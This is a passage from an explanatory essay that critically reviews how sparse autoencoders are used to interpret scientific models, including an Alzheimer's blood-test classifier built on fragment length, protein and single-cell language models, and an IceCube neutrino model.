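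For (3, 3), the encoder computes 3, 3 and 4.2. It keeps only the 4.2, and the decoder returns (2.52, 3.36). The loss is 0.48² + 0.36² = 0.36. Training adjusts the weights and directions to minimize the average loss, so the autoencoder learns directions that are useful for many embeddings.

Older sparse autoencoders have no limit k. They turn negative results into zeros and add a penalty for activity to the loss:

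L = |x − x̂|² + λ(a₁ + a₂ + … + aₘ)

In the example, 3d₁ + 4d₂ and 5d₃ both give exactly (3, 4). The penalty is 7λ for the first and 5λ for the second, so training favours the description with one feature. Goodfire used a newer kind of sparse autoencoder called BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active features across a batch of embeddings. Each embedding has k active features on average, but a complicated one can have more. Training usually also includes a small extra term to reactivate features that have become inactive.

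The autoencoder doesn't label the features, so someone has to look at which fragments activate each feature and work out what those fragments have in common.

### Nine features that follow fragment length

The researchers then used gradients to measure how much each feature contributed to the classification. The usual calculation multiplies a feature's activity by the effect of a small change in it:

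contribution of feature i = aᵢ · ∂y/∂aᵢ

where y is the classifier's output. If feature 3 in the example has an activity of 5, and each extra unit raises the output by 0.2, its contribution is 1.

Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length. This surprised the researchers, who had expected methylation to matter most because earlier studies had linked it to Alzheimer's.

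The features correlate with length but may not represent it. According to Liu and colleagues, fragments with little methylation are generally shorter than heavily methylated ones. A feature that responded to missing methyl groups would therefore also correlate with length, just as a neuron for "doctor" can look like a neuron for "male". One could separate the two by giving Pleiades artificial fragments of different lengths with the same proportion of methylated sites. The nine features also cover only the activity that the autoencoder reproduced, and a second autoencoder might divide the same activity differently.

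To look more closely at how Pleiades represents fragment length, Goodfire's researchers compressed its embeddings to three dimensions and found that fragments of increasing length lie along a smooth U-shaped curve. They then measured how sharply the curve bends at each point to find lengths that the network might represent especially precisely. Two of these were 147 bases, the length of DNA wound around a nucleosome, and 167 bases, the length of that DNA plus its linker.

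This is weak evidence about Alzheimer's. Fragments of about 167 bases are the most common in blood, so a network trained to predict blood DNA would probably represent them well even if they were unrelated to the disease. The researchers also describe the bend at 167 bases as a minimum in one place and a peak in another, so it is unclear what they counted as special.

### From seven billion weights to twelve

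If fragment length explains the classifier's success, a simple model that uses only length should also detect Alzheimer's. The researchers built one from seven measures of fragment length, including the mean, the median and the share of fragments shorter than the core of a nucleosome. They calculated each measure in 354 regions of the genome, chosen for four types of cell, giving 2,478 candidate features.

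Next they replaced the values with ranks, to reduce differences between laboratories. Suppose the median fragment lengths in three regions of a person's genome are 160, 165 and 170 bases, which gives the ranks 1, 2 and 3. If a delay in the laboratory shortens every fragment by 4 bases, the ranks stay the same, but they can change if the delay affects some regions more than others.

Even if none of the 2,478 candidates had any real connection with the disease, about 124 would be expected to show a statistically significant difference between patients and healthy people by chance. The researchers therefore repeated the selection 100 times, each time on a random sample drawn with replacement from the 81 people, and kept the 11 candidates selected at least 90 times. This removes candidates that depend on one or two unusual people, but it can't remove a chance difference spread across the whole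 group, because every sample comes from the same 81 people.

The final model is a logistic regression, like the single neuron that predicted aftershocks. It has 12 adjustable values, one for each of the 11 measures and a constant. Short fragments are prominent among the measures, which fits earlier findings in cancer.

Goodfire calls this distillation, but the researchers chose the measures because they separated patients from healthy people, not because they reproduced the classifier's outputs. Even if the simple model were as accurate as the classifier, the two could misclassify different people. Testing whether the simple model captures what Pleiades is doing would require comparing their scores person by person.

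### Results on 25 people

For comparison, the researchers used the same selection procedure on two other kinds of measure. One was methylation. The other, called *cell type deconvolution*, uses methylation to estimate what share of the fragments in a region came from the cell type associated with it. They tested all the models on the 25 people from OPTIMA:

| Measures in the model | AUROC | 95% interval |
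|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell type | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The interval for fragment length lies above 0.5, so there is some evidence of a real difference between the patients and the others. But the interval extends from barely better than guessing to almost perfect. If 12 of the 25 people had Alzheimer's, moving one patient from the highest score to the lowest would lower the AUROC by about 0.08.

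The gap between 0.78 and 0.55 is only tentative evidence that length generalises better than methylation. If the errors in the two figures were independent, the difference of 0.23 would have an interval from about −0.09 to 0.55. The true interval may be narrower because both models were tested on the same people, but Goodfire doesn't report one. The improvement from 0.78 to 0.84 is smaller and could easily be due to chance.

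There are also reasons not to dismiss methylation. The review *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research* describes how researchers used it to detect DNA from neurons in blood and identified every participant with Alzheimer's. *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer’s Disease* found that some methylation differences seem to depend on whether a person carries APOE ε4, a gene variant linked to the disease. If so, a methylation test might fail in a second group simply because a different proportion of its members carried the variant.

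The researchers also tested their final model on people with Parkinson's disease, and the AUROC was 0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62. They take this as a sign that the model detects Alzheimer's specifically, rather than brain damage in general. That may be right, but a model that didn't work on samples from a different study would get the same score. Ruling this out would require blood samples from Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients that the same laboratory had processed in the same way.

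The analysts' choices add uncertainty that the intervals leave out. They chose the seven measures, the four cell types, the use of ranks and the 90 percent threshold, and Goodfire describes no plan that fixed these choices in advance. They also compared six models on the same 25 people. If they had tried other versions on those people before settling on these, the best figures would be too high.

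### Disease, or what happened to the blood?

Even a result that held up in a large group might have little to do with Alzheimer's. Goodfire's researchers acknowledge that interpretability shows which features drive a prediction, but not whether those features reflect biology or artefacts of data collection.

Fragment length is a signal for which this is a serious worry. The review by Liu and colleagues lists several things that can change it:

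- *The tube.* In tubes containing the common additive EDTA, white blood cells release more of their own DNA if the laboratory is slow to process the sample.
- *Storage.* Temperature, transport, and freezing and thawing affect how well the fragments survive.
- *Meals.* In one study of healthy people, the share of short fragments rose within 30 minutes of eating, and the trend had reversed after two hours.

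If patients gave blood at a hospital appointment after lunch, while healthy volunteers gave it in the morning before breakfast, fragment length would be a shortcut, like the side markers on the X-rays. There is no evidence that this happened, and testing on a second group gives some protection, because a quirk of one clinic usually won't recur in another. But it would recur if both studies recruited patients and volunteers in the same two ways. Ranking the regions doesn't fully solve the problem either, because extra DNA from white blood cells could affect some regions more than others.

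The signal could also be biological but not specific to the brain. In *Cell-free DNA fragmentomes for noninvasive detection of liver cirrhosis and other diseases*, Annapragada, Foda and colleagues (2026) examined DNA fragments from 1,576 people and found changes in many conditions, including vascular and autoimmune disease. One of these conditions might be more or less common in people with Alzheimer's than in the comparison group.

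The 11 measures come from regions chosen for all four cell types, and Goodfire's researchers suggest that both brain and immune cells are contributing. But every cell in the body has the same regions in its DNA, so even when a region was chosen because its methylation marks neurons, most of its fragments in blood will come from other cells. Some of the regions also lie near genes known to affect the risk of Alzheimer's. This is less striking because the researchers started with regions chosen for their relevance to the disease, and they acknowledge that nobody has shown that the regions control those genes.

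### Did anyone need to look inside the network?

Prima Mente had thousands of possible biomarkers and limited laboratory time, according to Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection*. Goodfire presents the work as an example of "hypothesis triage", in which a network's internal features help scientists decide what to test first. The claim is modest, and triage is a sensible use of a network whose findings still need checking.

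The final comparison, however, involved only three kinds of measure. A researcher could have run the same selection procedure on all three without Pleiades and found that fragment length did best. Cancer researchers had been studying it for years. Liu and colleagues also describe an earlier exploratory study of Alzheimer's, in which patients had about as much cell-free DNA as healthy older people but significantly less of it at the peaks near 166 and 500 bases.

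That earlier study makes it doubtful that the finding is "novel", though Goodfire claims only that nobody had explored the idea systematically. It also makes the finding more believable, because the earlier result was obtained without the network or its training data. So the network may mostly have drawn attention to a neglected idea rather than revealed an unknown one. Still, the researchers expected methylation to perform best, and without the nine features they might not have tried length first.

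Goodfire and Prima Mente both have an interest in the result. Their staff carried out the work and published it on Goodfire's website, in a research post where they openly acknowledge the small sample. Goodfire also published a "Customer Story" about the work, in which it says that Prima Mente is working towards approval by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and invites other companies to get in touch. The companies' interest doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to want independent confirmation.

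### Evidence since January 2026

The customer story says that the biomarkers are being validated experimentally and that a publication will follow. As of October 2026, none seems to have appeared. Prima Mente's researchers have presented Pleiades at the machine learning conference ICML, but the abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model* describes tasks such as finding the parts of the genome that control genes, and doesn't mention Alzheimer's.

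The most relevant outside evidence comes from a larger study, *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*. According to its entry in a European data archive, fragment patterns detected Alzheimer's in a group of 645 older people, but the entry doesn't include an AUROC. The patterns included the fragments' sizes, where in the genome they came from and where they ended, so the study supports the general idea of detecting Alzheimer's from fragment patterns but doesn't test Goodfire's 11 measures.

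The study by Annapragada and colleagues probably used some of the same data, since the numbers of people are nearly identical, so the two shouldn't count as separate confirmations. In The Pathologist's *Diagnostics Explores the Fragmentome* (2026), that study's lead researchers call their results on neurodegenerative disease preliminary and say that much work remains to find out when fragments carry a signal specific to one disease.

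A proper test of Goodfire's model would fix the 11 measures and their weights beforehand, and use blood taken from patients and healthy people at the same clinics, in the same tubes and the same length of time after a meal. If the true AUROC is about 0.78, a standard approximation suggests that testing about 330 people, half of them patients, would narrow the confidence interval to roughly 0.73 to 0.83. Prima Mente may be able to recruit that many, since it is already using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 UK sites, according to GEN.

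Doctors would also want to know whether the measures add anything to the tests they already have. In August 2026 the FDA cleared PrecivityAD2, which measures amyloid and tau proteins in blood. WashU's *FDA clears blood test to aid evaluation for Alzheimer’s disease* (2026) puts the test's accuracy at more than 90 percent, though WashU scientists invented the underlying technology. The figure is for detecting amyloid plaques in the brain, which is not quite the same as diagnosing the disease, so it isn't directly comparable with Goodfire's AUROC. A more useful study would give the same patients both tests and check whether adding fragment length corrects any of the protein test's mistakes.

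## Protein, cell and neutrino models: what lists of learned features reveal

Goodfire's researchers wanted to know which features one diagnosis depended on. Other scientists use sparse autoencoders more broadly, listing all the features they can find in a model and comparing them with what is already known about proteins, cells or particles. A feature that matches a known pattern is a rediscovery, which is evidence that the method works but adds nothing to our knowledge of nature. A feature that matches nothing known could be a discovery, but it could also be noise, a quirk of the data, or something the network uses only for its internal calculations.

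### Matching features to known proteins

A protein language model learns to predict amino acids that researchers have hidden in a protein from the ones left visible. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) studied a small version of the model ESM-2, with six layers that each describe an amino acid by 320 numbers. For each layer, they trained sparse autoencoders that turned the 320 numbers into 10,240 features.

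They then compared the features with Swiss-Prot, a database that marks binding sites, structural motifs and other known parts of proteins. For each feature and each of 433 such concepts, they did the following:

1. They rescaled the feature so that its highest activity was 1, and counted it as active above a chosen threshold.
2. They calculated the precision, the share of amino acids with an active feature that also carry the label.
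3. They calculated the recall, the share of labelled regions in which the feature is active at least once.
4. They combined the two into F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).
5. They counted a match if F1 was above 0.5 both on the proteins they used to pair features with concepts and on 25,000 others.

Recall is usually the share of labelled amino acids on which a feature is active, but this gives low scores to features that respond precisely to a small part of a region. One feature is active on just two amino acids in a type of region that is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision is perfect, but it covers only 1.1 percent of the labelled amino acids, so its F1 is about 0.02. Counting recall by region raises its F1 to 1, because it was active on those two amino acids in every region tested. Counting by region is reasonable, but a feature can then match a label while responding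 to only a small part of what the label covers.

In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept, compared with at most 46 individual neurons in any layer. Many features match the same concept, since the matches involve at most 143 concepts. For example, three features respond to slightly different parts of the binding site in kinases, a large family of enzymes. Across the layers, Swiss-Prot concepts label less than 20 percent of the features.

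Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) took a similar approach in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*. They had the language model Claude annotate the results with information such as a protein's name, family and related pathways, according to The Scientist's *Researchers Decode How Protein Language Models Think, Making AI More Transparent*. These labels also describe what biologists already know. MIT News quotes Bonnie Berger, the study's senior author, as saying that identifying features "has the potential to reveal novel biological insights", which is a hope for later work.

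Laboratory tests give some evidence that the matched features are related to what proteins do. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* looked at mutations that change one amino acid. When a mutation silenced a matched feature at more positions, the protein had lost more of its function in the laboratory tests. The researchers hadn't used those tests in training, so the evidence is independent.

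A label that fits a feature in some genomes may still not fit it in others. The developers of Evo 2, a model trained on DNA, reported a feature for prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. *LAMBDA*, a set of tests for DNA models, tried this feature on other genomes. In some it was active only in the prophages, but in others it was noisy or active mostly outside them. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.636 on average, compared with 0.680 for an ordinary classifier built on Evo 2.

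Rediscovery also works with images. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Stevens, Beattie and colleagues (2025) applied the method to ecological photographs and found features for detailed parts of anatomy without using labels for body parts. They describe their tests as controlled rediscovery, because people could check the features against known answers. *Towards scientific discovery with dictionary learning* applied a related method to a model trained on microscope images of cells. It recovered cell types and the effects of genetic changes, which are harder to recognise by eye than body parts. Both studies present rediscovery as a step towards discovery.

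### Features without a label

Simon and Zou could check one kind of unmatched activity. One of their features marks a single amino acid in a short pattern called a Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. The usual scoring counts the exception as a false positive, but the surrounding region closely resembled the labelled ones, and another database, InterPro, listed a Nudix motif in that protein. A second feature similarly led them to a missing label for a type of enzyme region called peptidase S1.

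In both cases the network correctly identified information missing from Swiss-Prot. InterPro already had that information, so these finds filled gaps in one database but didn't add to biological knowledge. No one tested the proteins in a laboratory. Simon and Zou also used a feature to suggest binding sites in bacterial enzymes where Swiss-Prot listed none. That would be closer to a discovery, but they say these suggestions still need validation.

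These features all had labels already, and the surprise was where they were active. Most features have no label, partly because the catalogues are incomplete. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, a leading database of short functional motifs had only about 350 entries in 2025, because finding motifs by experiment is laborious. An unlabelled feature could therefore respond to a real motif that nobody has catalogued.

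Simon and Zou have some evidence that many unlabelled features aren't noise. They gave Claude examples of proteins that activated a feature strongly, weakly or not at all, and asked it to describe the feature and then use the description to predict the feature's highest activity in other proteins. Over 1,200 features, the typical correlation between prediction and measurement was 0.72, and it depended very little on how well the feature matched Swiss-Prot. But they also gave Claude information about each protein from the database, so the descriptions could rely on known protein families. A feature that can't be described in such terms might be either noise or especially interesting.

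Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, choose which unlabelled features to study by looking for those that help to predict a property of proteins but have no known function. They suggest that these features play a part in unknown mechanisms. This method is better than choosing at random, but a feature may help with prediction only because it is a shortcut, like the side markers on the X-rays. To check, a biologist would have to change the amino acids that the feature marks and see whether the protein behaves differently.

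### Shuffled networks and repeated runs

To test whether features came from training, Simon and Zou shuffled the weights within each part of ESM-2, which destroys what it learned, and trained sparse autoencoders on the result. None of the new features matched a Swiss-Prot concept, so the matches found in the original model depended on training and weren't produced by the autoencoder or the scoring. But hundreds of features from the shuffled network still corresponded to particular amino acids. These were easy to interpret even though the network had learned nothing. They reflect the input, which passes through even a random network in some form.

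The second control is to train the autoencoder again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same language model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one run with its closest counterpart in another and measured the cosine of the angle between their directions, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles. They counted a pair as shared if the cosine was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. By this standard, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example would count as different features, because their cosine is 0.6.

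Two autoencoder runs on a language model with 160 million weights shared only 42 percent of their features. On the much larger Llama 3 8B, with a larger autoencoder, two runs shared 30 percent. Even after nine runs on the smaller model, about 35 percent of the features in a typical run appeared in no other run.

The unshared features weren't all noise. One responded to a clear pattern, the abbreviated names of countries in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a sparse autoencoder gives one useful way of dividing up a network's activity, not a complete list of the features the network uses. The number of features on a list therefore depends heavily on the method, and the list may lack features that another run would have found.

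Their results come from language models, and stability varies with the type of autoencoder. Older autoencoders that penalize activity, like Simon and Zou's, produced more consistent features between runs than newer ones that keep only the k most active features. Before following up an unlabelled feature, researchers can easily check whether it returns in a second run. If it does, it is less likely to be an accident of the autoencoder, but it could still reflect a laboratory bias that the network has learned.

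### What the cell models learned about genes

A liver cell and a nerve cell use different genes, and biologists can measure how active each gene is in a single cell. The networks Geneformer and scGPT were trained on such measurements from about 30 million and 33 million cells, respectively. They treat a cell's genes somewhat as a language model treats words, and learn to predict some genes from the others. Kendiukhov (2026) listed the features each network had learned in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*.

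To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and checked whether they overlapped more than chance would predict with a known group, such as the genes for copying DNA. If a group contains 100 of 20,000 genes, a random set of 20 would include three or more of them only about once in 8,000 tries. Since there are thousands of groups to compare, Kendiukhov also corrected for the number of tests.

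| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Numbers describing a gene in each layer | 1,152 | 512 |
| Features listed, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Features with at least one label | 52% | 31% |

The labels on Geneformer's features are better evidence of what the model learned than the number of features. Kendiukhov adds up the features of 18 layers and compares the total with the size of one layer to conclude that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 times. Within a layer, there are about four features for every dimension because Kendiukhov set the autoencoder to have four times as many features as dimensions.

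In another test, Kendiukhov switched off 50 labelled features in Geneformer, one at a time. The typical feature affected predictions for genes in its labelled group 2.36 times as much as those for other genes, so many of the labels describe what the features do in the model. The same test on scGPT showed no such difference, perhaps because Kendiukhov had to replace the real gene activities with a constant.

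A network can learn which genes belong together without learning which genes control which. If gene A switches on B and C, B and C will rise and fall together although neither affects the other, and a network can use this pattern to predict C from B without representing A's role. To test whether Geneformer had learned which genes control which, Kendiukhov used data from an experiment in which other researchers had turned down one gene at a time in a line of leukaemia cells. For 92 of 100 genes, turning the gene down changed at least one feature. Of the 100 genes, 48 make transcription factors, which control other genes. If Geneformer had learned which genes these control, turning one down should change features for its known targets. That happened for only 3 of the 48.

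One possible reason was that the autoencoders had been trained only on leukaemia cells, so Kendiukhov trained new ones that also covered immune, kidney and lung cells. The best result rose to 5 of 48 factors, but the three that had passed before all failed, so the successes may well have been luck.

Kendiukhov concludes that the limitation is in Geneformer itself. This is plausible, and a companion study supports it. That study found that both models' attention weights, which control how much the network draws on one gene when it processes another, also reflected which genes are active together rather than which control which. But the new control rules out only one alternative explanation. The database of known targets covers only a fraction of the real ones, there were 20 cells for each gene, and typically only two or three features changed. Running the same test on the raw measurements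 would be a useful control, because if they don't reveal a factor's known targets either, the result is weak evidence about Geneformer. Kendiukhov also didn't run the test on scGPT.

Two further studies mapped how features affect each other inside these models. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports that switching off 120 of Geneformer's features had 52,116 effects on features in later layers. The study calls 80 percent of these effects inhibitory because switching off the first feature lowered the second. A biologist would mean the opposite by that word, since if B falls when A is removed, A was supporting B. The links are also between features in a model, not genes in a cell.

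The other study, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026), traced the effects of every active feature in one layer of Geneformer. Of the 20 most connected features, 8 (40 percent) had no biological label. That share is not unusually high, because about 48 percent of all features in that layer had no label in Kendiukhov's list. It therefore doesn't show that the model depends on unknown biology. The result is still a good reason to study unlabelled features too, since some of them are among the most influential.

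Kendiukhov also looked for signs that the unlabelled features are meaningful, and found that at least 95 percent of them tend to be active together with labelled ones. But nearly every feature belongs to one of only 6 to 12 large groups per layer, so an unlabelled feature would almost certainly have labelled neighbours anyway. Kendiukhov acknowledges this, and says the evidence suggests that most of these features aren't random noise but doesn't show that they have biological meaning.

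### A neutrino model with unused information

Physicists often know more precisely than biologists what a feature should respond to, because they can simulate the events. IceCube is a neutrino detector buried in Antarctic ice. When a neutrino hits something there, the resulting particles give off faint light, which sensors record as a series of pulses. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies PolarBERT, a network that reduces these pulses to a summary of 256 numbers. A small second network, the direction head, estimates the neutrino's direction of travel from this summary alone.

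The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 1,024 features on the summaries of simulated events, and tested the features in three stages, using different events for each:

- *Association.* Does the feature distinguish events with a certain property from events without it?
- *Selectivity.* Does it still do so among events that are alike in five other ways, such as the number of pulses and the total amount of light?
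- *Use.* Does changing the feature alter the output more than changing similar features does?

Most of the 1,024 features corresponded to none of the properties tested, and only three passed the second stage. The clearest was active for events with a lot of light and few doubtful pulses. Its AUROC was 0.91, or 0.79 after the matching. A similar feature appeared in all four training runs and met the full standard in three. A feature for events with mostly doubtful pulses met the standard in only one run, so the list was only partly stable here too.

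The list was also incomplete. No feature in the last layer represented how deep in the detector an event was, but an autoencoder trained on the second layer found one with an AUROC of 0.986. A property missing from one list may therefore still be represented somewhere in the network.

The direction head hardly used the bright-clean feature. Removing it increased the average error by 0.03 degrees, about as much as removing unrelated features, whereas replacing the whole summary with an average one changed the predicted direction by 56 degrees. Another feature, which tended to increase with the amount of light, strongly affected the predictions, but both raising and lowering it made them worse, and it had failed the selectivity test. The head seems to work best when this feature is near its normal value, and doesn't simply use it as a measure of brightness.

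The researchers reasoned that information about how clean an event is might be more useful for estimating the error in a predicted direction. They trained another small network, the uncertainty head, to predict this error from the same 256 numbers. Removing the bright-clean feature raised the predicted error by roughly a third. Removing 194 features that are more active in cleaner events about doubled it but hardly affected the direction head. A feature's importance therefore depends on the task as well as on the network.

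The uncertainty head also helped identify events with accurate direction estimates. Across all events, the typical error in direction was 51 degrees. The amount of light was the best single measurement for selecting accurate events, and keeping the 20 percent with the most light reduced the error to 20 degrees. Keeping the 20 percent with the lowest predicted error reduced it to 3.2 degrees.

This is a practical benefit, but it is unclear how much of it came from the list of features. The uncertainty head uses the whole summary, not just the features people had identified, and a simple linear model trained on the same numbers did equally well. The bright-clean feature alone would have been a poor guide, because it is active in only about 14 percent of events. The list gave the researchers the idea for the uncertainty head and helped to explain what it uses, but physicists could have trained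 one without listing the features. Physicists already expected bright, clean events to be easier to reconstruct. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues present the result as a check that their method can find features that matter, not as a discovery about neutrinos.
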